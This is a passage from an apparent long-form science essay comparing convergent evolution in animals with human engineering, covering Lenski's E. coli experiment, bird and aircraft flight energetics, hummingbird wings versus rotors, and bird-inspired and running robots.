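Simon Conway Morris, one of the palaeontologists whose work on the Burgess fossils Gould relied on, reached the opposite conclusion. He argues that living things face the same problems again and again, that few solutions work, and that lineages reach those few from many different starting points. He compared evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along the easiest path to the ocean, according to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, a study of fish from extreme habitats. In *Evolution* (2010), Conway Morris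 extends the argument to microbes. Bacteria and archaea, two ancient branches of single-celled life, separately evolved a rotary motor that spins a swimming filament. Both also include species that tolerate great heat or strong brine, and he thinks this makes microbes on other planets somewhat predictable.

Conway Morris and Gould disagree partly because they describe outcomes at different levels of detail. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs, which were extinct reptiles, both evolved the streamlined shape of a fast fish. If evolution were replayed and produced streamlined swimmers with no backbone, Conway Morris could point to the shape and Gould to the missing backbone, and both would be right. Their disagreement is substantive when a feature is rare, as with human-like intelligence. It has appeared only once, so nobody can tell from the record whether it was likely.

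Blount and colleagues suggest New Zealand as a natural replay of evolution. It had no native land mammals apart from bats, and its animals came to include kiwis, giant flightless moas, a flightless parrot and a bat that forages on the ground. Little of this fauna resembles that of other countries. But New Zealand is a test of only one of Gould's two ideas, what happens when evolution starts with different ancestral stock. The kiwi, which sniffs out worms at night, could also count as having converged with small mammals in its way of life.

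### Counting the failures

Conway Morris and others have compiled long lists of convergences, but these lists don't show how often lineages in similar conditions failed to converge. Sabre teeth evolved at least three times among the Carnivora, the order that includes cats and dogs, and once each in two other groups of mammals. They would be a highly predictable outcome if six lineages had faced the conditions that favour them, but a rare accident if five hundred had. Nobody knows the number, because a lineage that failed to evolve sabre teeth looks like any other predator. Blount and colleagues point out that it is just as easy to list one-offs, such as elephants, chameleons, octopuses, the platypus, and *Welwitschia*, a desert plant with only two leaves. There are also designs that no animal has evolved, such as wheels, and nobody could list them all.

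It is also hard to decide which lineages faced the same conditions. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both dig grubs out of wood and eat them. The woodpecker uses a hammering beak and a long bristly tongue, and the aye-aye uses chisel-like teeth and a long thin finger. Each lineage adapted the body parts it already had. A biologist who defines the problem as getting grubs out of wood will count this as convergence, while one who compares anatomy will count it as a failure to converge.

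Some resemblance is due to chance alone. In 2008 the biologist Tristan Stayton simulated traits that drifted at random through family trees, with no selection, and found that species on distant branches often ended up alike. This happened more often with more species and fewer traits. It happens largely because there are so many pairs of species that some will match; 100 species make 4,950 pairs. Random drift through a family tree also produced the false trade-off fronts that Sun and Zhang found.

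A resemblance between species is better evidence of selection when it correlates with a particular environment. Plants have evolved two modified forms of photosynthesis that lose less water many times, nearly always in lineages that now live in dry regions, and drift would not produce that pattern. In anoles, leg length also correlates with perch width on island after island.

If a feature evolved only once, that does not necessarily mean it was improbable. The first lineage to evolve it may have taken over the niche and kept others out. Enrique Muro and colleagues argued in 2025 that the origin of complex cells was likely, even though it happened only once, because simpler cells were running out of practical ways to find new proteins. Their argument is theoretical, and a single event cannot confirm it.

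### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Laboratory experiments solve the counting problem, because the experimenter knows how many populations faced the same conditions. The longest began in 1988, when Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from nearly identical ancestors. Every day a researcher moves 1% of each population to a flask of fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes six to seven generations, until the glucose runs out. The bacteria reproduce without exchanging genes, so every difference comes from new mutations. Every 500 generations the team freezes samples that it can later revive. Barrick (2025) reports in *Return of the coli* that the team had just frozen the samples for generation 82,500.

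The populations changed in many of the same ways. After 50,000 generations, a typical population's fitness, measured in direct competition, was about 70% higher than the ancestor's, and Lenski (2017) reports in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* that any two populations usually differed by only a few percent. According to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025), the cells also became larger and now begin growing as soon as they reach fresh medium, whereas the ancestor took about an hour.

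The populations also tended to change in the same genes, though rarely through the same mutations. In the populations with normal mutation rates, more than half of the mutations that altered a protein fell in 2% of the protein-coding genes. Lenski concludes that selection caused this pattern, because if certain spots in the DNA mutated more easily, the same letters should have changed repeatedly. This helps to separate selection from the bias towards easily found forms that Johnston and colleagues described, at least for these genes.

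However, equally fit populations can differ in design. When researchers moved the twelve populations to other foods, their performance differed considerably from one another. Half of them evolved much higher mutation rates. In one population, two types have coexisted for over 40,000 generations, one better at using glucose and the other at using acetate, a waste product of glucose. Small differences in fitness have also persisted, which suggests to Blount and colleagues that the populations are climbing different fitness peaks. None has reached its peak yet, and a curve with no upper limit fits the fitness data better than one that levels off.

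### The population that eats citrate

The flasks also contain a second food, citrate. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces it to a 1950 recipe, which included a large dose because citrate made penicillin more effective in a screening test. Later laboratories kept the recipe after they had stopped doing the test. Lenski's medium therefore has about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose, but *E. coli* cannot normally take up citrate when oxygen is present.

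After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to do so and then grew several-fold. None of the other eleven had evolved it by 80,000 generations, when Barrick reviewed them in August 2024, even though each had produced billions of mutations.

The change might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that this population happened to have accumulated. Zachary Blount, Lenski and a colleague tested these explanations by reviving bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and letting them evolve again, thousands of times. If one rare mutation was enough, citrate users should have appeared equally often from every starting point. They reappeared fewer than twenty times, and only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later, so something in the population's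 history had made the change more likely.

Leon and colleagues later found out why the early bacteria had missed it. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but keeps it switched off when oxygen is present. In the successful population, a mutation copied the gene and placed the copy next to a switch that works in oxygen. The team inserted this arrangement into older strains and measured what it did to their fitness:

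- In the original ancestor it gave an advantage of about 1%, barely enough to detect. Rival mutations that improved growth on glucose were worth far more at that stage, and bacteria carrying them would have driven a weak citrate user extinct.
- Among 23 strains from later in the population's history, it was harmful in 11, and in five of those it lowered fitness by more than 20%. Adapting to glucose had closed off the route to citrate.
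- In the strain where it actually arose, it gave an advantage of about 2%. By then large improvements on glucose had become scarce, so the first citrate users survived long enough to pick up the mutations that made them good at it.

Adapting to a different food, acetate, seems to have made it possible again for the cells to evolve growth on citrate. According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, this earlier adaptation had changed the cells' metabolism so that taking in citrate became slightly useful instead of harmful. The benefit was a side effect of selection for growth on acetate.

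The twelve populations shared an ancestor, an objective and a set of constraints, yet one of them came to live on a different food. This counts against the conditional version of the convergence claim, at least as a strict rule. Matching objectives and constraints made most features repeat, but did not guarantee that every population would make the largest single improvement.

Other microbiologists dispute how much history mattered. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues reported 46 separate citrate-using mutants of *E. coli*, which appeared within 12 to 100 generations when the bacteria were starved for long periods with citrate available. They concluded that Lenski's daily transfers had made the change rare, because the bacteria spent too little time each day in conditions that favoured it. Lenski accepted the data but not the interpretation, since his own revived bacteria had also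 produced citrate users within weeks when they came from late enough samples. Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, judged the dispute to be more about semantics than science. The two sets of results are compatible. *E. coli* can evolve citrate use, and how often a population does so depends on its history and on how steadily the conditions favour the first weak step.

### Replays with other organisms

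Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 evolution experiments on 17 species, mostly microbes. They chose the studies for variety rather than at random, so the survey gives no overall rate of convergence. In these experiments, populations that started out identical usually improved by similar amounts. They differed more in their physical traits, and most in their genes. In one exception, five identical populations of algae evolved under raised carbon dioxide, and some adapted in a very different way from the others.

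Some of the experiments put populations with different histories in the same environment. Michael Travisano and colleagues took one bacterium from each of the twelve flasks after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three populations from each, and fed them maltose, another sugar. Their fitness on maltose varied widely at first, but most of the variation had gone after 1,000 generations. Selection can thus erase the fitness differences left by a short history, though traces often remain in the genes. Populations converge less the longer they have been apart and the more their earlier environments differed, which agrees with the comparison between anoles and fliers.

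Another set of replays used a different population of Lenski's, in which two lineages had competed and the one that was less fit early on had eventually won. When the team reran the contest, that lineage tended to win again, because its genes left more room for large improvements later. Selection acts only on present fitness, so it had not favoured the lineage for this potential, and the lineage could easily have died out before the potential made any difference.

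More recent experiments show the same pattern. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* reports on two distantly related yeasts that evolved in the laboratory for 10,000 generations. In such experiments, fitness rises along a predictable, slowing curve, while the exact mutations are usually unpredictable. The genes that selection alters in budding yeast also differ substantially from those it alters in *E. coli*, but the two have evolved in different media, so ancestry may not be the only cause. *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* (Patton, Meraz and colleagues, 2025) found that the earlier history of *E. coli* populations restricted how far they could diversify in a spatially structured habitat.

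Losos thinks that listing more convergences and failures to converge is no longer useful, and that biologists should ask why convergence happens in some cases and not others. In the experiments, close relatives under steady, similar selection converged most, which partly answers that question. But the experiments lasted tens of thousands of generations at most, in simple environments, and in many of them the lineages were still diverging at the end.

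### Tinkering and inherited flaws

Natural selection also produces some designs that an engineer would reject. The biologist François Jacob explained why in *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977). An engineer draws up a plan and orders the right materials, whereas evolution works more like a tinkerer who has no plan and uses whatever is available, so old parts end up with new jobs. In the citrate eaters, for example, a copy of an old gene ended up next to another gene's switch. A lineage also cannot start again from scratch.

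The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the voice box, is the standard example of a poor result. It branches off a larger nerve from the brain. On the left side it continues into the chest, loops under the main artery from the heart, and runs back up to the throat. In a giraffe this detour is several metres long. In fish, the corresponding nerve runs directly to the gills, passing behind one of their arteries. As the descendants of fish evolved necks, the heart and its arteries moved down into the chest and pulled the nerve with them. Each small increase in length did little harm, whereas a shortcut would have required the embryo to grow the nerve on the other side of an artery.

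A rare condition in humans supports this explanation. In fewer than about one person in a hundred, the artery that normally holds down the nerve on the right side develops in the wrong place, and the nerve runs straight to the voice box. The direct route therefore works, but it comes with an abnormal artery, so selection cannot easily favour the direct route alone. The long nerve also supplies branches to the windpipe and gullet on its way, which some anatomists raise as an objection, but other branches could reach them without sending the voice box's own fibres through the chest.

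The vertebrate retina is a more doubtful case. Its light-sensitive cells are at the back, so light must pass through layers of nerve cells to reach them. The nerve fibres leave through a hole in the retina, which causes a blind spot. An octopus's nerve fibres are behind its light-sensitive cells, so it has no blind spot. Biologists have often cited this contrast as proof of bad design.

Later research found advantages in the vertebrate arrangement. The light-sensitive cells sit against a layer that recycles their pigment, with a rich blood supply just behind it. In 2007 Kristian Franze, Andreas Reichenbach and colleagues showed that long support cells in the retina guide light through the nerve layers much like optical fibres, so less light scatters than anatomists had assumed. Ronald Kröger and Oliver Biehlmaier argued in 2009 that an inverted retina saves space in small eyes, because the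 nerve cells occupy room inside the eyeball that would otherwise hold only fluid.

These findings show that the retina performs better than its layout suggests, but they don't show that the layout evolved because of these advantages. The light-guiding cells may have evolved later to compensate for a layout that was already established. At the point of sharpest vision in the human eye, the nerve layers are pushed to the side, which would be pointless if they didn't degrade the image. Nobody has found a use for the blind spot, although it does little harm because each eye covers the other's gap.

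## Flight: birds and aircraft compared

The inventors of the aeroplane could start from scratch, unlike the giraffe's ancestors, but they chose to borrow some features from birds. They faced the same air and gravity as birds but had different materials and a different source of power.

### Lift, drag and thrust

To fly, a bird or an aeroplane has to support its weight and keep moving forward. Its wings push air downwards, and the air pushes back with equal force. The upward part of that force is lift. Drag is the air's resistance to forward motion, and thrust is the forward push that counters it. In steady, level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag.

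Lift takes more energy at low speed. Life Itself's *Planes II*, a chapter by the physicist David MacKay, explains why with a deliberately crude model. The flyer passes through still air and leaves behind a downward-moving tube of air about as wide as its wingspan. A slow aeroplane meets less air each second than a fast one, so it has to push that air down faster, and the energy of moving air grows with the square of its speed. This is why airliners extend flaps before landing, which makes the wing larger and steeper. A bird coming in to land spreads its wings and tail.

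Ordinary drag, by contrast, grows with speed. Adding the two gives the thrust needed at a speed *v*:

thrust = ½*c*ρ*Av*² + (*mg*)²/(2ρ*Sv*²).

Here *m* is the flyer's mass, *g* the strength of gravity, ρ the density of the air, *A* the flyer's frontal area and *S* the cross-section of the tube. The drag coefficient *c* is lower for a more streamlined body. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, so at the most efficient speed half the energy goes into staying up and half into moving forward. The thrust at that speed is *mg* × √(*cA*/*S*), a fixed fraction of the weight.

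A flyer's lift-to-drag ratio is its weight divided by its thrust. In this model, the ratio depends on shape but not on size or air density. MacKay lists ratios of 18 for an early Boeing 747, 17 for an Airbus A320, 20 for an albatross and 12 for a common tern. The model predicts a best speed of about 870 km/h for the 747, which cruises at about 900 km/h, and about 50 km/h for the albatross, which cruises at 50 to 90 km/h. It is less accurate on thrust, predicting 130 kilonewtons for a cruising 747 when the real figure is about 200. Even so, the same equation describes both flyers tolerably well, though it doesn't explain why the albatross flaps its wings and the 747 does not.

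### Separating lift from thrust

A flapping wing can produce thrust because lift acts at right angles to the air flowing over the wing. As the wing sweeps down and the bird moves forward, the air meets the wing from ahead and slightly below, so the lift tilts forward. Most of the lift holds the bird up, and the rest pulls it forward. On the upstroke, the bird partly folds or twists the wing so that it doesn't cancel the lift and thrust from the downstroke.

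A flapping wing is complicated because it has to provide both lift and thrust. Rafee Nekoo, Rashad and colleagues (2025) note in *A review on flapping-wing robots* that Giovanni Borelli had explained the twist of a bird's wings, and the muscles needed to move them, by 1680. They also report that rigid flapping wings cannot produce enough thrust for a flying robot, so the wings must sweep, twist and bend as well. A designer who chooses flapping wings therefore has reason to adopt other features of a bird's wing, even without aiming to imitate one.

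In 1799 the English baronet George Cayley avoided the problem by sketching an aircraft with a fixed wing for lift, separate paddles for thrust and a tail for stability. According to Rafee Nekoo and colleagues, the tail came from his studies of birds. The idea of using a different part for each job did not come from those studies, and it allowed later inventors to work on wings and control in gliders before anyone had a suitable engine.

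Machines can fly by flapping their wings. Chin, Matloff and colleagues (2017), in *Inspiration for wing design*, date the first stable winged flight by machines to the 1870s, when inventors flew small models, some with propellers and some with flapping wings. The first known flying machine, a Chinese toy from about 400 BC, was made of feathers on a stick but flew as a spinning rotor, a mechanism that no bird has.

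Otto Lilienthal copied birds more closely than Cayley did. He measured the lift of flat and curved surfaces, studied storks, and published a book in 1889 that treated bird flight as the basis of aviation. His gliders had curved wings and a tail, and he steered them by swinging his body. He also began to build machines that used flapping wingtips for propulsion, as birds do. He made about 2,000 flights before a crash killed him in 1896.

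Wilbur and Orville Wright took an idea about control from birds. Wilbur had noticed that soaring buzzards seem to recover their balance by twisting their wing tips, and the brothers rigged cables to twist the wings of their biplanes in a similar way. They did not copy the flapping. When their early gliders produced less lift than they had calculated, they built a small wind tunnel and in 1901 tested about 200 model wings of different shapes. They kept the curved wing section but made it shallower than Lilienthal's. They also treated the propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral, with its lift pointing forward. The Flyer of 1903 had fixed wings for lift and propellers for thrust.

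Orville later played down what he and Wilbur had learned from birds. He compared learning from them to learning a trick from a magician, whose movements make sense only to someone who already knows what to look for. Hayes and Ford say much the same about the airfoil. Later designers moved further from the bird by replacing the twisting wing with a stiff one that has hinged flaps, called ailerons, near its tips, but they kept the curved section and the tail.

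Birds flap their wings to produce both lift and thrust, whereas propeller-driven aeroplanes use wings for lift and propellers for thrust. *Forward flight of birds revisited. Part 1* derives equations for a flapping bird's spare thrust and climbing power. Despite the difference in mechanism, these equations are the same as those for a propeller-driven aeroplane when muscle power sets the limit.

### What muscles and engines allow

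The power needed for flight is thrust times speed. For each kilogram of flyer, this is *g* × speed ÷ lift-to-drag ratio. An albatross at 14 metres per second needs about 7 watts per kilogram of body, and a 747 cruising at 250 metres per second needs about 136. According to Stanford Engineering's *Hummingbirds vs. helicopters*, vertebrate muscle typically delivers roughly 100 watts per kilogram of muscle, and hummingbird muscle about 130, so even a bird made entirely of muscle could not keep up with a 747. The jet can fly this fast because its engines deliver about 3,000 watts per kilogram of engine at cruise.

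Flight gets harder as birds get larger. For flyers of the same shape, the model's best speed grows as the sixth root of mass, so a bird 64 times heavier than another should fly twice as fast. It then needs twice as much power per kilogram, but its muscle delivers only about as much per kilogram as the smaller bird's. This helps to explain why the heaviest flying birds alive today weigh less than 20 kg. Some extinct pterosaurs were much heavier, but soaring probably helped them a good deal. Engines freed aircraft from this power limit, which is one of the tightest constraints on the size and speed of birds.

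Muscle is also well suited to flapping. It can only pull, and only over a short distance, before it has to relax, so it works well in a limb that moves back and forth. An engine or electric motor turns a shaft, so a propeller is the simple choice and flapping needs extra machinery. Rafee Nekoo and colleagues report that large flapping robots use ordinary motors with gears and linkages to turn rotation into wingbeats. They say the complexity of flapping machines was one reason engineers neglected them for many years while fixed-wing aircraft and multirotor drones advanced.

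Birds and aircraft face different constraints besides power supply. A bird's wing has to develop from an embryo's front limb and keep working while the bird replaces its feathers, whereas a factory finishes an aeroplane before it flies. Birds take off without a runway and land on branches, while an airliner needs a long runway, but cargo can make up about a third of a full 747 freighter's weight. Chin and colleagues add that the bodies of birds and bats must also let them move on the ground, cope with harsh weather and attract mates, so not every feature is there for flight. In bird and bat wings, bone and muscle form one system that both carries the load and changes the wing's shape, while robots usually have separate structures and motors.

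### The energy used to carry a kilogram

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compared flying animals with flying machines to learn how human designers measure up to evolution. The original version of *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) covered two animals and nine machines. The monarch butterfly flew at least 3,000 times as far per unit of energy as any of the machines. Measured by mass times distance per unit of energy, the wandering albatross was two to eight times as efficient as the best machine, a Boeing 747-400. *Flights of wonder*, a post announcing the results, said that evolution had "mostly won".

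The result changed in October 2022, when AI Impacts added a tenth machine, the Airbus Zephyr S, a 75-kg solar-powered drone that flies in the stratosphere for weeks at a time. The Zephyr scored about 50 times as high as the albatross on mass times distance per unit of energy. The butterfly still led on distance per unit of energy, but only by a factor of about 200.

Mechanics provides a check on these figures. To cover a distance *d*, a flyer has to do work equal to thrust times distance, or *mgd* divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. If only a fraction of the energy *E* that it uses becomes useful work, then

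*md*/*E* = (lift-to-drag ratio × efficiency)/*g*.

Multiplying each published score by *g* (9.8 m/s²) therefore gives the lift-to-drag ratio times the efficiency. The efficiency cannot exceed 1 if the score counts all the energy used. The table applies this calculation to six of the twelve entries, using AI Impacts' middle estimates.

| Flyer | Distance per kilojoule (m) | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Implied lift-to-drag × efficiency |
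|---|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer | 0.13 | 0.042 | 0.4 |
| Monarch butterfly | 350,000 | 0.21 | 2 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.0078 | 0.47 | 5 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.61 | 6 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 1,490 | 111.7 | 1,100 |

The 747 passes the test, because multiplying a lift-to-drag ratio of 18 by an engine efficiency of one third gives 6. The score comes from AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400* (2020), which used a fuel consumption of 10.77 kg per kilometre and a weight between empty and fully loaded. UBC's *Air Transport* uses basic physics to reach a similar result of 1.5 megajoules per tonne-kilometre, or 0.67 kg·m/J.

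Zephyr's score cannot be a measure of all the energy the drone used, because that would require a lift-to-drag ratio of at least 1,100, and the best gliders reach about 70. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides a flight of 56,000 km by the energy in a single battery charge, about 37,600 kilojoules (24 kg of batteries at 435 watt-hours per kilogram). But solar panels recharge the batteries for each night's flying, as Airbus' *High-altitude flight powered by the sun* explains. AI Impacts also gives the flight's duration as 26 days, which was the previous record. The U.S. Army's *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation* (2022) states that this flight lasted 64 days.

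If the batteries recharged fully once a day, the drone used about 64 charges. Its score then falls from 111.7 to about 1.7 kg·m/J, and its distance per kilojoule from 1,490 metres to about 23. Even these figures are too high, because they omit the electricity that went straight from the panels to the motors in daytime. The original method also gives a drone a higher score for staying up longer, even if the aircraft itself is no better. In 2025 a Zephyr flew for 67 days, according to AALTO's *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight* (2025), and every additional kilometre would have raised its score.

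The albatross has a similar advantage because it gets much of its energy from the wind. Wind is slower just above the waves than higher up, and an albatross gains energy by repeatedly climbing and diving between the two layers. *Differential impacts of wind and waves on albatross flight performance* (Maywar, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes how energy from wind and waves keeps the birds soaring and reduces flapping. *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (Fernandez, 2020) divides the bird's average ground speed, 12 metres per second, by its metabolic power, about 50 watts. This calculation counts only the energy from food.

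An 8-kg albatross with a lift-to-drag ratio of 20 needs nearly 50 watts of mechanical power to fly at 12 metres per second in still air. If its muscles are about as efficient as a person's, a metabolism of 50 watts could supply only 10 to 12 watts of that, and the wind has to provide most of the rest. Without wind, the albatross would achieve about 0.4 to 0.5 kg·m per joule of metabolic energy. This is slightly less than the 747 achieves per joule of fuel, because the jet's more efficient engines outweigh the bird's slightly better lift-to-drag ratio.

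AI Impacts stated that it had left out energy from wind and sunlight. This makes sense for an albatross if what matters is how much food it needs, since a bird that needs fewer fish can raise more young. But under the same rule, Zephyr's fuel use would be zero and its score infinite. The published figure of 111.7 measures neither all the energy used nor the energy that somebody had to supply.

The butterfly leads mainly because it is so light. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) assumed, for its best case, that monarchs soar on air currents 85% of the time, using little more energy than at rest. Flapping uses 24 to 31 times as much energy as soaring, according to estimates in University of Toronto Mississauga's *Tactics and Vectors 98/99*. By AI Impacts' rough figures for powered flight alone, a monarch covers 100 to 140 km per kilojoule, still thousands of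 times farther than any of the machines. The machine that came closest before Zephyr was a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on about a gallon of fuel. It weighed some 8,000 times as much as a monarch, which weighs 0.6 grams. Per kilogram carried, the model did at least as well as a flapping monarch.

AI Impacts calls the comparison weak evidence, because the sample is small and none of the flyers was optimised purely for either measure. In the 2020 version, it remarked that scores for mass times distance fell in a fairly narrow band, and suggested that the band might be natural for some reason. The band is narrow because the score depends only on lift-to-drag ratio and efficiency, and neither varies enormously among practical flyers. Gliders with very long, thin wings have lift-to-drag ratios above 20, so a ratio near 20 is not a physical limit. An albatross and a 747 have similar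 ratios because both have to compromise between low drag and other needs, such as a wing that is strong enough and not too long.

### Bejan's scaling claim

According to Bejan and his co-authors, the rule for engine mass is one of several scaling rules that aircraft share with flying animals. Inside Science's *Development Of Airplanes Is Like Biological Evolution, Engineer Says* (2014) lists others: larger aircraft fly faster, farther and more efficiently; wingspan increases with body length; and fuel load increases with body size. Bejan concluded that the history of aircraft lets people watch evolution within a human lifetime, and that biologists would benefit most from the work.

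Some of these regularities follow from the balance of lift and drag, without the constructal law. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Box models and conservation* (2008) estimates the energy of a flight, for both planes and birds, as weight times distance times the square root of a drag coefficient. The same balance explains why speed rises with size. At the level of physical law, then, the claim is well supported but not very surprising.

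In MacKay's model, a flyer's range does not depend on its size. Range is the flyer's efficiency times its lift-to-drag ratio times the share of its weight that is fuel, multiplied by a distance of about 4,000 km that depends only on gravity and the energy per kilogram of fat or jet fuel. If nearly half the starting weight is fuel, birds and planes should both manage roughly 13,000 km. In 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird that weighs well under a kilogram, flew about 13,560 km from Alaska to Tasmania without stopping. The 747's record is 16,560 km. Large airliners do fly farther than small ones, but airlines also buy them for longer routes and fill them with more fuel, so the trend need not come from size itself.

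Inside Science also reported objections from two scientists. One of them, Robert Blake, who studies animal movement at the University of British Columbia, said that biological evolution has no goal and makes no conscious decisions, so technology is more like the breeding of farm animals. His point is a good reason not to treat aircraft history as a model of how species evolve. It weakens the scaling claim less, because a designer with foresight and a process without it can end up with the same proportions. Blake also objected that Bejan's equations assume steady airflow and wings that don't flap, which suits an albatross but gives "ludicrous results" for a hummingbird.

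Axel Kleidon, a geophysicist at the Max Planck Institute in Jena, found the constructal law too vague because it isn't a mathematical statement that can be quantified and applied to new subjects. If so, the aircraft data give the law little support, since it made no specific numerical prediction that they could have contradicted. Flyers also vary more than a single trend suggests. A chart by the Dutch aeronautical engineer Henk Tennekes plots energy use against speed for birds, cars and the 747. Times Higher Education's *350-ton bird outperforms budgie* reports that the chart shows budgies to be poor flyers and gulls to be about equal to cars.

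### Hummingbird wings on a helicopter rig

Hovering allows a closer comparison, because engineers now build helicopters about the size of a hummingbird. In *Hummingbird wing efficacy depends on aspect ratio and compares with helicopter rotors*, Kruyt, Quicazán-Rubio and colleagues (2014) spun 26 wings from 12 hummingbird species like rotor blades, at the speeds and angles typical of each species. They measured the lift and the torque, or turning force. Torque times the rate of rotation gives the power needed to hold up a given weight. They then tested the blades of the Black Hornet, a tiny military helicopter, the same way.

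The blades performed about as well as the average hummingbird wing, but the wings of Anna's hummingbird, the best species, were about 27% more efficient, Stanford Engineering reports. The experiment compared only wings, and it spun them, which removed the bird's main handicap. Hummingbirds have to flap because their shoulders cannot rotate freely, and one that could spin its wings would need only about half as much energy to hover. The machine's advantage over the best birds is therefore that it spins its blades, not that the blades themselves are better. The result also makes it harder to generalise from the report in *Biological Engineering* that flapping is more energy-efficient in very small machines.

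The hummingbirds' wings had similar proportions across species, with an average aspect ratio (length divided by width) of about 3.9. The ratio is 4.7 for the Black Hornet's blades and much higher for most aircraft wings. Stanford News' *Stanford engineer helps crack mystery of bird flight* (2015) describes a follow-up in which the team tested model wings from stubby to slender. Slender wings, like helicopter blades, were extremely efficient when they met the air at a shallow angle. At the steep angles that hummingbirds use, they stalled, meaning the air separated from the surface and lift collapsed. Wings of hummingbird proportions needed about 20% less power at these steep angles.

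The difference comes from the leading-edge vortex, a small whirlwind that forms along the front of the wing and keeps the air attached to it. The vortex is stable only out to about four wing-widths from the wing's base. Beyond that the wing stalls, so making it longer helps little. Most hummingbirds, insects, bats and other birds have wings with aspect ratios between 3 and 4. David Lentink, who led the research, called this "a remarkable example of evolutionary convergence" and thought it also explained why engineers choose different wings.

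This is better evidence of convergence than a shared outline, because insects, birds and bats evolved their wings separately and the experiment identifies a reason for the proportion. It may not be the only reason, though. *Scalability of resonant motor-driven flapping wing propulsion systems* points out that a longer wing is also harder to stop and reverse at each beat, which would favour short wings even without the vortex. Not every animal has the best proportions, since very stubby wings like those of flies performed worst in the follow-up.

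Machines can also outdo hummingbirds by flapping. *Outperforming hummingbirds' load-lifting capability with a lightweight hummingbird-like flapping-wing mechanism* describes a device that beats its wings 40 times a second, close to the 44 of a hovering rufous hummingbird. Its wings are symmetrical, so they stroke back and forth in a level plane, while the bird tilts its stroke by 14 degrees and curves its wings differently in each direction. The builders based the device on the bird, so the likeness comes from copying, not convergence. Still, the device shows that some details of the bird's stroke are unnecessary for lifting a heavy load.

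### Drones with a bird's tasks

Robot builders have attempted several tasks that birds do well and airliners cannot do, such as landing on a branch, and most have copied only part of the bird. In 2021 William Roderick, Mark Cutkosky and Lentink attached a pair of legs, modelled on those of a peregrine falcon, to a drone that flies with four rotors instead of wings. The force of landing folds the legs and closes the claws around a branch, so the grip needs no separate burst of power.

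In 2024 Won Dong Shin, Dario Floreano and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL presented RAVEN, a drone that also combines features of birds and aircraft. It has fixed wings, a propeller and bird-inspired legs, which let it walk, hop over gaps and jump into the air. The researchers found that jumping considerably increases its take-off speed and uses less energy than taking off with the propeller alone. Such legs can be worth their weight on a small drone that has to take off from rough ground. An airliner would gain nothing from them, because it has a runway and would have to carry their weight for the whole flight.

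PigeonBot II, which Lentink's group presented in 2024, has wings and a tail made with real pigeon feathers and constantly adjusts their shape. Like a bird, it can therefore fly without the upright tail fin that nearly all aeroplanes use. It still gets its thrust from propellers, whereas a 700-gram robot that Raphael Zufferey and colleagues reported in 2022 flaps its wings and lands on a branch with a claw.

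Size still limits flapping robots. Rafee Nekoo and colleagues report that large ones weigh about 500 grams on average and become less able to hover as they get bigger and beat their wings more slowly. Flexible wings have an advantage in cluttered places because they can survive collisions. Chin and colleagues judged in 2017 that no engineered wing was as robust as feathers or a bat's membrane, and that a wide gap remained between flying robots and flying vertebrates.

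None of these drones is an independent test of convergence, because their designers had studied birds first. The features they left out are more informative. With a light motor available, most designers kept the propeller or rotor even when they wanted a bird's feet or feathers. Perching doesn't always require feet either. In 2016 a team at Harvard landed an insect-sized robot on the undersides of a leaf, a piece of wood and a sheet of glass, using a small patch that clings with static electricity. This worked because the robot was light, and a heavier one would need a stronger grip.

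## Running, wheels and materials: machines compared with animals

Perching drones need legs only for landing and take-off, but a running robot depends on its legs the whole time, and until recently most animals could easily beat one. In *Why animals can outrun robots*, Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) sought to explain why. They compared runners on range (how far a runner gets without help), agility (speed, jumping and turning) and robustness (how well it maintains both on rough ground, under a load or after an injury). Animals led on all three, even though they also have to grow from a single cell, heal and reproduce.

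### Five parts of a runner

Burden and colleagues then divided runners into five subsystems and compared the biological and engineered versions of each.

| Subsystem | Where animals lead | Where machines lead |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Fat yields over twice as much usable energy per kilogram as engine fuel, and 50 times as much as batteries | Batteries deliver more power per kilogram, and a fuel tank fills at least ten times faster than digestion |
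| Frame | Bone is very good at stopping cracks from spreading | For its weight, carbon fibre is 3 to 5 times as stiff as bone and about 10 times as strong |
| Actuation (moving the limbs) | Muscle gives 2 to 5 times as much turning force per kilogram as a motor without gears | Motors reach at least 10 times the power per kilogram, and waste far less energy |
| Sensing | A person has about 250,000 touch and stretch sensors, and a robot has a handful | Strain gauges detect much smaller forces |
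| Control | Brains have far more neurons and connections than artificial networks of the same type | Signals in a network cable arrive at least 1,000 times sooner than in a nerve |

Some of the animals' advantages are easy to explain. Cells convert about 70% of the energy in fat into a form that muscles can use, while an engine converts about 25% of its fuel's energy into motion. Simple engineering can overcome others. For example, a gearbox gives a motor as much turning force as muscle, at least in robots the size of a dog or a person. At insect size, biological parts compare better with engineered ones.

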